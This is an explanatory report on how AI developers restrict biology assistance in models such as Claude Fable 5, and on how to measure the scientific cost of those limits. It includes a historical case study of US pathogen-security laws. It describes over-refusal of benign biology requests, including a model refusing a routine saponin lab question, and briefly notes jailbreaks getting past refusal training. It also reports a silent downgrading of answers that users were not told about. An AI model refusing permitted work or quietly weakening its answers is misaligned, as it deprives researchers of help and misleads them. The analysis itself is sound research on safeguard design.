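# Measuring the scientific cost of restricting dangerous capabilities in AI models

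## How AI companies restrict biology in their models, and why

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain a laboratory method, analyse a gene sequence or help to design a protein. The companies that run them limit this help because skills that speed up vaccine development could also speed up the development of a biological weapon. A researcher who runs into these limits works more slowly, uses a weaker tool or abandons the work. Any estimate of the harm to science has to start from how the limits operate, since a blocked request, a downgraded answer and missing knowledge in a model affect research differently.

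The underlying problem is dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose methods or results someone could also use to cause serious harm. For example, a live vaccine contains a weakened form of a living pathogen, so its makers have to grow the organism they want to protect against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The steps are the same whoever carries them out, and a model usually has only text to judge by, so a question about culturing a virus can read the same from a vaccine laboratory as from an attacker posing as one.

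### The layers of restriction

Developers can step in at several points between the raw training data and the answer on a user's screen.

The earliest layer of restriction is in the training data. Models learn biology from the scientific papers, books and online discussions in that data, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in an introduction to biological risk. If a developer leaves out papers on, say, making viruses spread more easily, the model never learns from them. Users then get a vague or wrong answer, with no sign that the gap is deliberate. To lift the restriction for one trusted customer, the company has to supply the missing material or train another version of the model.

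The next layer is refusal training. After a model has learned from its data, the developer trains it further to behave as the company wants, which includes declining dangerous requests. A refusal is a response in which the model, or a filter around it, declines to help, and the user can see it. This layer is strong enough to interfere with the company's own safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results that accompanies the model, describes a "helpful-only" version trained without the safeguards. Testers used this version for much of the work on weapons because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use tasks. Underperformance is harder to count than refusal because a user cannot easily tell whether an answer is the best the model can do.

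Refusal training is known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past it. To address this, developers can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic added such classifiers to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it built them. Staff first sorted uses of the model into three kinds: prohibited uses, uses that could be permissible but also bear on weapons, and clearly permissible uses. They called this the classifier's constitution. They used it to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on these to block the harmful exchanges and pass the permitted ones. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic worried more about long, repeated help with making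 one than about single facts that anyone can look up.

When a classifier flags a request, the system may pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company's own apps switch models automatically and tell the user which one handled the request. Programs that call the model through its main programming interface get no fallback by default. The system blocks the request and returns a reason, and the programmer has to arrange a retry or opt in to the switch. A laboratory that has built Claude into its own analysis software may therefore have a request blocked when a colleague using the chat window would get a somewhat weaker answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article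 from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Evaluators who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with work that another model had done.

AI companies can also limit a model without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, users saw a notice when the biology filter was applied, but requests for help with building advanced AI models got deliberately weakened answers with no notice. After critics objected, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with an ordinary fallback within two days of the launch. The hidden limit didn't involve biology, but a study that counted only refusals and notices would have missed it.

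Anthropic also uses offline monitors to review conversations afterwards. These perform better than the live classifiers because they are less constrained by time and computing power, but they run too late to stop an answer. With Fable 5, the company began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A company that finds misuse can close the account, and the user sees the ban but not the monitoring that led to it. Scientists who worry about a ban may stop asking questions, which would not show up in a log of blocked requests.

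The outermost layer of restriction is to offer separate versions of a model to different customers. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, which is for anyone, and as Mythos, which has some of the filters lifted and is for customers Anthropic has vetted.

Only the first two of these layers are built into the model itself. Classifiers, monitors, bans and vetting depend on the company's control of the service, so they do not restrict someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run outside the developer's control.

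### Claude Fable 5 at launch

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available. The company kept the narrow weapons classifier and added a much broader one. Anthropic announced in its launch post that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next-best model. In August, the company said it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked".

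Part of Anthropic's reasoning was that it could no longer be certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. Its example was the adeno-associated virus, a simple virus that gene therapists use to carry treatments into cells. Testers asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic argued that the same skill could enable malicious users to design dangerous viruses. The test only partly supports this argument, because by Anthropic's own account shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting.

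The system card compares the model with two thresholds. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic treated the new model as having reached it. The upper one covers models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and thought that the unfiltered model could significantly help a well-resourced attacker. It therefore applied the broad biology filter as a precaution. Much of the evidence came from expert ratings in exercises that Anthropic ran or commissioned.

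Another concern, which Anthropic described in August, was that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The company cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If this is right, a filter that catches only openly malicious wording will miss the most dangerous attackers.

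The remaining reason for the broad filter was timing. A precise classifier needs rounds of tuning, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for one would have delayed general release by weeks or months. A crude filter let everyone outside biology use the model immediately. The estimated loss to biologists depends on which alternative the filter is compared with. If Anthropic had delayed the release, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which is the model the fallback gave them anyway, so by that comparison they lost little. But they lost nearly everything Fable 5 offered in their field if the alternative is a release with a precise filter from the first day.

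Users soon found that the classifier was broad. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, described tests by journalists in which "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms went to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier fired at the start of new Claude Code sessions, including some where the only input was the word "Hello". One plausible explanation is that the programming tool sends project files along with the first message, and the disease-modelling files triggered the classifier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes similar checks on a later model, Claude Opus 5, where files, memory and search results can all trigger the cybersecurity filter. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that other users' sessions stopped in the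 middle of a task.

Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes the many users who never ask about biology, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers fired for working biologists. For them, the share could have been close to 100%. Anthropic also suspended Fable 5 for a time after the launch before restoring it, so any before-and-after comparison of usage has to account for the gap.

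### False positives and false negatives

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a request that the developer's rules allow but the filter blocks. A false negative is a request that the rules forbid but the filter lets through.

These classifiers typically score each request by how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system receives 10,000 biology requests, of which the rules allow 9,900 and forbid 100.

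| Filter | Allowed requests blocked | Forbidden requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, low threshold | 2,970 | 3 |
| Original, high threshold | 198 | 15 |
| Retrained | 297 | 1 |

With a higher threshold, the original filter blocks 2,772 fewer legitimate requests but lets through 12 more forbidden ones. Every threshold involves this tradeoff because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. The retrained filter makes fewer errors of both kinds than the original does at its low threshold because its scores separate the two groups more cleanly. Adjusting the retrained filter's threshold still trades one kind of error for the other, but the tradeoff is less severe.

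The rarity of forbidden requests also affects what a filter blocks. Even the retrained filter in the example blocks 396 requests, of which 297, or three in four, are legitimate. When forbidden requests are this rare, even a fairly accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate ones. The share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, here 3%, is a more useful measure of how much the filter hinders science.

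A company that worries more about missing harmful requests than about blocking harmless ones will deliberately set a low threshold for blocking. Anthropic illustrates this with a diagram in which requests run from clearly benign, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. The blocking line falls on the benign side, some way before dual-use begins. Anthropic calls the gap a safety margin, where the classifier blocks requests even though they are very likely harmless. At launch the margin was very wide. Anthropic counts these blocks as false positives even though it placed the line there knowingly, which seems right because the rules don't target those requests. By contrast, when the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about virology, it is applying its rules correctly, and making it more accurate won't let the question through.

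### The August 2026 revision and after

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution to add detailed exemptions for benign uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology would mostly get an answer from Fable 5 itself, and clinicians would get more help with their work.

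Anthropic continued to block requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with others it considers dual-use. These requests now went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" and promised to close this gap by giving vetted researchers access.

An estimate of scientific cost should not simply multiply the launch figure by 0.15, because the 85% drop in biology fallbacks overwhelmingly helped students, patients and doctors. A virologist whose questions all fall in the blocked areas may have seen no change. Suppose the launch filter produced 100 biology fallbacks and the new filter produces 15 on the same requests. Those 15 include all the dual-use requests the new filter still catches, plus any remaining mistakes. Dual-use work therefore made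 up at most about 15% of the original fallbacks, apart from any dual-use requests that the new filter lets through. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the safeguards as firing 85% less often on benign requests about "elementary biology and medical questions", which is a smaller category than all biology-related fallbacks.

Anthropic says that it moved the boundary to permit more requests and that the classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, but it is also unclear how much each change contributed to the drop. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for false negatives before or after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up any safety to achieve the drop.

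Anthropic kept this arrangement in later releases. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, had the same biological safeguards, and questions about life sciences research and development still went to the Opus models. The Fable 5.1 system card again explained that the model did not reach the upper weapons threshold, but that its biology abilities were advanced enough to keep the wider block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the same two kinds of access. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone with strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

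Scientists outside the vetted programme can still use the Opus models directly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 answers biology questions without handing them to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. So for requests that Opus will answer, biologists affected by the Fable filter lose the difference in performance between Fable and Opus on that task, plus any time lost when the system stops a job instead of switching models.

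## Deciding what counts as a scientific cost

A biologist who gets an answer from Opus instead of Fable has lost something. Before any data come in, anyone estimating that loss has to decide which kinds of loss to include, what to compare the restricted model with, and whose losses to count. Two estimators who decide differently can start from the same log of blocked requests and disagree about whether the restriction harmed science at all.

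### Kinds of cost

Limits on an AI model can cost legitimate science in six ways:

- Scientists lose time when they reword a blocked request, take it to another tool or do the work by hand.
- They get lower-quality help from a weaker model, and may not notice what is missing.
- Projects finish late, or the people running them give up.
- Some scientists avoid a topic because they expect trouble with the filter or fear losing their account.
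- Some people cannot get permission at all, often because they work for a small institution or for none.
- Those who can get permission spend time applying for it, renewing it and keeping the records it requires.

Lost time and weaker help are the easiest costs to study because company logs record blocks and fallbacks. The logs don't include scientists who stay away, so the more people a restriction deters, the smaller its cost will look.

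Earlier research rules show how requiring permission can shut people out. Much of the compliance work is the same for institutions of any size. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites a survey on the cost of following the US National Institutes of Health's data-sharing policy. Institutions with more than $100 million a year in federal research funds estimated the cost at nearly $1.4 million a year. Smaller institutions estimated just over $1 million, a much larger share of their resources. The National Academies add that some small and medium-sized institutions turn down research that carries even a slight risk of breaking a rule.

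The six kinds of cost overlap. If a block takes up 20 hours of a scientist's time and the project finishes three days late as a result, an estimator who adds the hours to the delay has counted one loss twice. The loss from waiting is also easy to overstate. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2024), which tells Australian officials how to estimate the cost of new rules, counts a delay only for the time when the applicant was otherwise ready to start. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that waits six weeks for access to a model has lost only two weeks if the samples it needed took four of those weeks to arrive.

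### Error cost and policy cost

Error cost is the loss to science from false positives, such as those produced by the wide safety margin around Fable 5 at launch. Policy cost is the loss when the rules deliberately block dual-use work by legitimate users. The continuing block on professional biology is an example, and it applies even to the 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

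The same blocked request can fall under either heading. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests written in sets of three, each set repeating one task with different targets. In one set, the task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks tightly to a chosen target. The benign version targets EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs act on. The borderline version targets a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use version targets a bacterial toxin on the US select agent list, which covers pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and cleared staff may legally possess and use.

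Suppose a model refuses the EGFR request and the cancer researcher loses an afternoon. Weidener and colleagues class the target as benign, so under their classification the refusal is a mistake and the loss is error cost. Anthropic, however, lists molecular design among the areas it considers dual-use for Fable 5. If a binder for EGFR falls within that area, the filter is working as intended when it blocks the request, and the same loss is policy cost.

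The two costs have different remedies. A more accurate classifier reduces only error cost. To reduce policy cost, a developer has to change the rules or give some users looser ones. A developer could also cut its false positives to zero by broadening the rules to cover the requests it wrongly blocks, but scientists would still be blocked. Anyone estimating these costs should therefore note which version of the rules was in force and report both costs and their sum.

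To sort real blocks into the two groups, someone who knows the field has to read a sample of blocked requests and apply the rules by hand. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, describes refusals as tracking the wording of a request more than the underlying biology, so a block is poor evidence of whether the rules prohibit the request.

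Policy cost also depends on who counts as a legitimate user, and being a scientist isn't enough to qualify. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. An estimate that counts every block on a working scientist as a cost will include some blocks that most people would want.

### Choosing the counterfactual

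The scientific cost of a restriction is the difference between what would have happened without it (the counterfactual) and what did happen. Several counterfactuals are possible, and the same restriction can have a net cost under one and a net benefit under another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory tries to use a restricted model for 100 jobs a month. The filter allows 60 of them, which take two hours each. It blocks the other 40, which the laboratory does with last year's model. Those take five hours each, four for the work and one for the interruption, so the month's jobs take 320 hours in all. A narrower filter would block only 10 jobs. Each job would take four hours with last year's model alone, four and a half with an open-weight model, and eight with no AI.

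| What the laboratory would otherwise have had | Hours for the same 100 jobs | Effect of the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, unrestricted | 200 | 120 hours lost |
| The same model with a narrower filter | 230 | 90 hours lost |
| Last year's model | 400 | 80 hours saved |
| An open-weight model | 450 | 130 hours saved |
| No AI | 800 | 480 hours saved |

Comparing the restricted model with an unrestricted one measures all the science lost to the restriction. This baseline is the natural choice for someone weighing that loss against the danger, although few developers would consider releasing an unrestricted model to everyone.

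Comparing against the narrower filter suits a developer choosing between two filters. If the narrower filter blocks only what the rules forbid, 90 of the 120 hours are error cost and the other 30 are policy cost. Anthropic's products Fable and Mythos already allow this comparison.

If the developer would not have released the new model without the filter, the right comparison is with last year's model. The laboratory then gains, because the 60 jobs that pass the filter go faster than before.

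If a scientist can switch to an open-weight model, that is the model to compare with the restricted one. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples, and why it works best in salty solution. Laboratories use this method to remove human DNA before they sequence the microbes in a sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick graded its report at 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both scored 85% at their highest effort settings and cost $0.99 and $0.05 respectively.

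The two researchers lost some minutes and less than a dollar to the refusal, if those open models are the baseline. The cost relative to Opus 5.5 without its filter is unknown, because nobody saw the answer it would have given. This case involved only one question and one grader, but the problem is general. Testing a substitute shows how good the substitute is, but measuring the cost also requires knowing how good the blocked answer would have been.

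A comparison with no AI measures the restricted model's value to science, which differs from the scientific cost of the restriction. That value also varies with the task. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports a randomised trial in which language models gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory work. In a separate study, the group with AI completed more of the laboratory tasks, but the study was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Other studies found that AI helped substantially with biology done on a computer. These studies tested non-experts, so they provide little evidence of how much an experienced virologist gains.

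### Lost work and moved work

When one laboratory drops a project, another may still do it. Suppose a group in Ohio abandons a study of a virus because its model keeps refusing to help, and a group in Singapore publishes the same result eight months later. The world has lost eight months, the United States has lost a project, and the Ohio scientists may have lost a grant. Any of these losses is reasonable to measure, but an estimator has to decide at the start whose losses to count and keep to that choice, because a total that adds the Ohio laboratory's abandoned project to the world's eight-month delay is meaningless.

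Work can also move between topics. When a virologist switches to studying gut bacteria, the money that would have funded the virology funds the new research instead. The loss to science is the difference in value between the two projects. Measuring only the decline in virology overstates that loss because it leaves out the value of the gut bacteria research.

If a scientist continues the project with another tool, the scientific cost is the time spent switching, plus any drop in quality. If they switch to an open-weight model, the developer can also no longer monitor their use. That may reduce security, but it should be counted separately from the scientific cost.

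### The cost formula

A simple formula covers the part of the cost that an estimator can count in hours:

hours lost = users × requests per user × share blocked × [s × t1 + (1 − s) × t2] + time spent on applications

Here s is the share of blocked requests with an adequate substitute, t1 is the time lost when there is one, and t2 is the time lost when there is none. The part in square brackets is therefore the average time lost per blocked request.

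The approach resembles the Standard Cost Model, a method first developed in the Netherlands that many governments use to estimate the cost of paperwork. Its basic idea, according to a guide on the Canadian government platform GCcollab, is price multiplied by quantity. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis multiplies the time a task takes by the hourly cost of labour, the number of times people perform it and the number of people affected. The formula for AI restrictions leaves out the labour cost, so its result is in hours. An estimator who wants a sum of money can multiply the hours by an hourly wage. The Australian default is about A$85 an hour including overheads, but a wage measures what an employer pays for an hour of work, which may differ greatly from the value of the science done in that hour.

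Users are the legitimate scientists inside the chosen boundary who bring work to the model, not everyone with an account.

Requests per user should cover a fixed period, such as a year, and the estimator has to decide what counts as one request. In a chat, each question can count as one. But Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of design tools, a refusal at any step ends the whole job. If each of ten steps independently has a 5% chance of being blocked, about 40% of jobs will stop before the end. For such work, it is better to count the whole job as one request.

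The share of requests blocked has to be measured on the same scientists as the other figures in the formula, with each scientist weighted by the number of requests they send. Suppose one scientist sends 10 requests and the filter blocks none, while another sends 190 and it blocks half, for a total of 95 blocked requests. The average of the two scientists' block rates is 25%, and 2 users × 100 requests per user × 25% gives only 50. Dividing all blocked requests by all requests gives 47.5%, which brings the formula's result to the correct 95.

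The value of s depends on what the estimator accepts as adequate. Constantinides and Quick collected eight answers to the saponin question. Two of the eight pass if adequate means a grade of 80%, and seven pass if it means 70%. The estimator should fix the standard before seeing the grades.

The times t1 and t2 are extra hours compared with the counterfactual, so both depend on the counterfactual chosen. The time lost with a substitute, t1, includes noticing the block, setting up the other tool and checking a less reliable answer. The time lost without one, t2, is mostly the time it takes to do the work by hand. A scientist who gives up spends no extra time, but entering zero would count the abandoned project as no loss. The estimator can instead enter the hours the job would have taken by hand, or leave abandoned jobs out of the formula and list them separately.

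Time spent on applications should include the time of applicants who fail and of administrators who help applicants. Official estimates can be limited to paperwork. CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2024), a notice from the US public health agency, estimated that forms and records under the select-agent rules take 3,504 hours a year nationwide, including five hours for a new registration and one hour a year for each of 233 security plans. That total excludes the work of running a secure laboratory. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* says a later proposal raised the total to 8,919 hours, partly because of a new form and changes in the number of respondents, and partly to correct earlier underestimates.

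### What the formula leaves out

The formula starts from blocked requests, so it misses research that people never attempted because of the restriction, such as when a doctoral student hears about the filter and picks a different subject. In government costing, the Office of Impact Analysis likewise excludes most opportunity costs, meaning the value of things people could not do because of a rule, but it asks officials to discuss the significant ones separately. Anyone estimating the effects of AI restrictions can also discuss significant missed research separately.

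The formula also gives every hour equal weight, although a few scientific results are worth far more than the rest. Suppose 1,000 blocked projects include one whose value equals that of all the others together. An estimator who follows up 50 projects at random has a 95% chance of missing it, and will then put the average loss at about half its true size. Enlarging the sample reduces this risk only slowly. This is probably the most serious weakness of any estimate in hours, because the value of research may lie mainly in rare cases that a sample is likely to miss.

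Some costs compound because scientists build on each other's results. If a restriction lowers a field's growth from 10% a year to 9%, its output is about 1% lower after one year than it would have been, and almost 9% lower after ten. Multiplying the first year's loss by ten would therefore badly underestimate the total loss over the decade.

Burdens from different sources may compound. The university association AAU cites a survey of more than 11,000 researchers, which found that their administrative load comes from many requirements set by different agencies and offices rather than from a few very onerous ones. An hour lost to an AI filter may do more harm to a researcher who already loses much of the week to paperwork, but the formula counts that hour the same for everyone.

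### Choosing an outcome measure

An estimator can measure hours within weeks, but the figures often come from people's own guesses, and readers can read too much into them. The widely quoted *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) asked US scientists who led federally funded projects how they spent their research time, and the 13,453 who replied said 42% of it went to meeting requirements. The National Academies give a similar figure, "more than 40 percent", for time spent on administrative and regulatory matters.

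That 42% is much too high as an estimate of what regulation costs. More than half of it went to writing grant proposals (15.4% of research time) and reports (7.6%), much of which scientists would do under any system of competitive funding. Australian officials would exclude such business-as-usual costs. A rule requiring airports to have fences, for example, adds no cost for an airport that would have built one anyway. Only 26% of the scientists invited to the survey replied, and the most frustrated may have been the most likely to do so. A more useful number from the same survey is the four hours a week that respondents thought they could recover with adequate administrative help, because it compares their situation with a specific alternative.

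Hours also measure effort and not results. A scientist who saves an afternoon may spend it on a better experiment or on email.

Papers are closer to a result, and databases make them easy to count. But counting them gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one, and authors can split one study into several papers. The count also stays the same when scientists move from a restricted topic to an easier one. An AI model that refuses to discuss a virus may still help a laboratory write up its work, so the laboratory's paper count could rise while its research gets worse.

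Citations help separate important papers from minor ones, but they take years to build up and depend on how many people work in the field. If a restriction drives half the researchers out of a subject, those who remain will be cited less, even if their work is as good as before, because they have fewer colleagues to cite them.

A patent shows that someone expected a discovery to be useful, but many discoveries never lead to one, and companies file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. Manufacturers may also keep a production method secret instead of patenting it. A fall in patents could therefore reflect a change in business strategy.

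Clinical milestones, such as a first human trial or a drug approval, are the closest of these measures to patient benefit, but they are slow and rare, and they depend heavily on funding and regulators. Suppose a field averages four approvals a year and a restriction cuts that by 10%. The loss is 0.4 approvals a year, but chance alone moves the annual number up or down by about two, so it would take around a century of data to see the drop clearly.

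Hours are the main measure available so far for limits that AI companies introduced in 2026. Restrictions placed on pathogen research in the early 2000s are old enough to have affected papers and citations as well.

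## Estimating lost output: pathogen research under the US security laws of 2001 and 2002

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Congress then tightened control of dangerous pathogens through the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002. Because grant databases and journals cover the years before and after these laws, researchers could compare the grant money spent per paper on restricted pathogens in the two periods. The result is one of the few numerical estimates of the research lost to a biosecurity rule, but it is easy to misread.

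### What the laws required

The list of select agents predates both laws. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a fake laboratory letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recalls that no law then prevented anyone from acquiring them. From 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only stored one, so the CDC's list was probably incomplete when the FBI asked in 2001 which laboratories held anthrax.

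The PATRIOT Act made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify. The penalty is up to ten years in prison. The act also barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents at all. The eight categories of restricted person include people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, and most nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism.

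The 2002 act extended the registration requirement from transfers to possession and use. Registered institutions had to secure their laboratories, accept inspections, and limit access to people who needed it and had passed a background check. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes how a person gets approved. The institution asks the government to add the person to its registration and receives a unique number for them. The person fills in a form and sends it to the FBI with two sets of fingerprints. If the FBI finds nothing disqualifying, the CDC issues a letter of approval.

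Laboratories also had to keep inventories and get approval for each transfer. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who studied the laws' effects, told Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists had to record precise volumes even when moving a dropper of virus between containers in the same laboratory.

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that the government expected the rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. In September 2009, only 388 institutions were registered and 13,609 people had clearance, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Some institutions may have given up their pathogens instead of registering, or the forecast may have been too high.

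### The Carnegie Mellon study

Beatrice Dias, Casman and two colleagues published their analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after the laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover, as a control. They left out papers that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles. They took funding figures from a database of National Institutes of Health grants and a RAND Corporation database of federal research spending, and they interviewed scientists by telephone.

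Dias and colleagues found that the restricted fields grew by most of their measures. Papers per year and research funding both rose markedly after 2002. Even after allowing for the extra funding, they found that many new scientists began publishing on the live pathogens, with no such influx among *Klebsiella* researchers. However, many of the newcomers soon left. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees, in which case the turnover may reflect a rush of student funding more than the rules.

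CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that several predicted harms did not appear. There was no mass exodus of US scientists, and work did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. More institutions took part than before, and the US Army collaborated more.

The results on foreign collaboration were mixed. Grant reported that US laboratories were working less with foreign ones on both pathogens, but in the study itself, joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and decreased for anthrax, specifically in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. This is odd because the rules restrict that work least. Scientists may have pulled back further than the law required, or something else may have changed after 2001, such as the difficulty of getting a visa.

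Anthrax researchers published an average of 17 papers per million dollars of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. For Ebola, the figure fell from 14 to six. Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research.

### Adjusting for the control organism

The two- to fivefold increase comes from a simple before-and-after comparison. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, with output falling from 26 to 17 papers per million dollars, and the select-agent rules cannot have caused that directly. Whatever did probably affected anthrax and Ebola research too, so an estimate of the rules' effect should exclude it. This adjustment is a simple form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted field with the change in a similar unrestricted one.

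The adjusted figures in the last row of this table are this reference's own calculation from the published averages.

| | Anthrax | Ebola | *Klebsiella* (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per $1 million, before | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Papers per $1 million, after | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Cost per paper, before | $59,000 | $71,000 | $38,000 |
| Cost per paper, after | $333,000 | $167,000 | $59,000 |
| Crude increase in cost | 5.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
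| Increase relative to control | 3.7-fold | 1.5-fold | – |

The crude increase in cost per paper is the earlier number of papers per million dollars divided by the later one. This is 17 ÷ 3 = 5.67 for anthrax, 14 ÷ 6 = 2.33 for Ebola, and 26 ÷ 17 = 1.53 for the control, *Klebsiella*. Dividing by the control's increase gives 5.67 ÷ 1.53 = 3.7 for anthrax and 2.33 ÷ 1.53 = 1.5 for Ebola. If papers per million dollars had fallen only by the same proportion as for *Klebsiella*, anthrax research would have produced about 11 per million dollars after 2002 instead of three, and Ebola research about nine instead of six.

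These figures are less precise than they look because the published averages are rounded to whole numbers, so a "3" could stand for anything from 2.5 to 3.5. Rounding alone could put the adjusted anthrax figure anywhere from about 2.9 to 4.8, and the Ebola figure anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.8.

The Ebola result also depends on comparing the falls in output as proportions. Ebola research fell by eight papers per million dollars and the control, *Klebsiella*, fell by nine, so subtracting one fall from the other would suggest that Ebola research did slightly better than unrestricted research. Proportions make more sense here because a general rise in costs, such as higher salaries, reduces output by a similar proportion in every field, and *Klebsiella* research started with more papers per dollar. Still, an effect that changes sign under another reasonable-looking method is weak evidence, and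 most of the case for a large effect depends on the anthrax result.

### Other explanations for the fall

Morse, who worked at the CDC and had co-chaired the committee behind the original 1997 rules, argued that the increase "cannot be attributed solely" to the select-agent regulations. Morse noted that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the scientists were doing, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also requiring scientists to cover more of their salaries from grants.

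The control accounts for salaries, because *Klebsiella* researchers work at universities too. It accounts much less well for animals and containment. After 2001 the government wanted vaccines and drugs against bioterrorism. Because it would be unethical to infect people to test an Ebola vaccine, developers have to show that it works in animals that get sick the way humans do, while meeting drug regulators' strict documentation standards. Such a study can cost millions of dollars and yield one paper. If funders moved from basic biology to vaccine testing, papers per dollar would have fallen even without new security rules.

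The increase in funding is an even bigger problem for the comparison. The US institute that funds most infectious disease research had $270 million for bioterrorism research in 2002 and between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. Papers lag behind grants by years, so a jump like this lowers papers per dollar for a while even if nothing else changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field gets $10 million a year and publishes 170 papers. Its funding then jumps to $50 million a year, but it keeps publishing 170 papers a year for three years before output rises in proportion. In those three years the field publishes 3.4 papers per million dollars, which matches the anthrax figure, even though its scientists are no less efficient. Over the first six years the average is about 10. Dividing by the control would remove this effect only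 if *Klebsiella* funding had jumped in the same way. A better comparison would match each year's papers with the grants of two or three years earlier.

Some of the money also went into buildings. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, counted nearly $17 billion in federal funds for bioweapons-related research and development from 2001 to 2007, including over $1.7 billion for construction. If a tenth of the anthrax money in the databases was for construction, excluding it raises the later figure only from 3 to about 3.3 papers per million dollars. Unproductive spending of any kind would have to take up 73% of anthrax funding to explain the whole gap between anthrax and the control.

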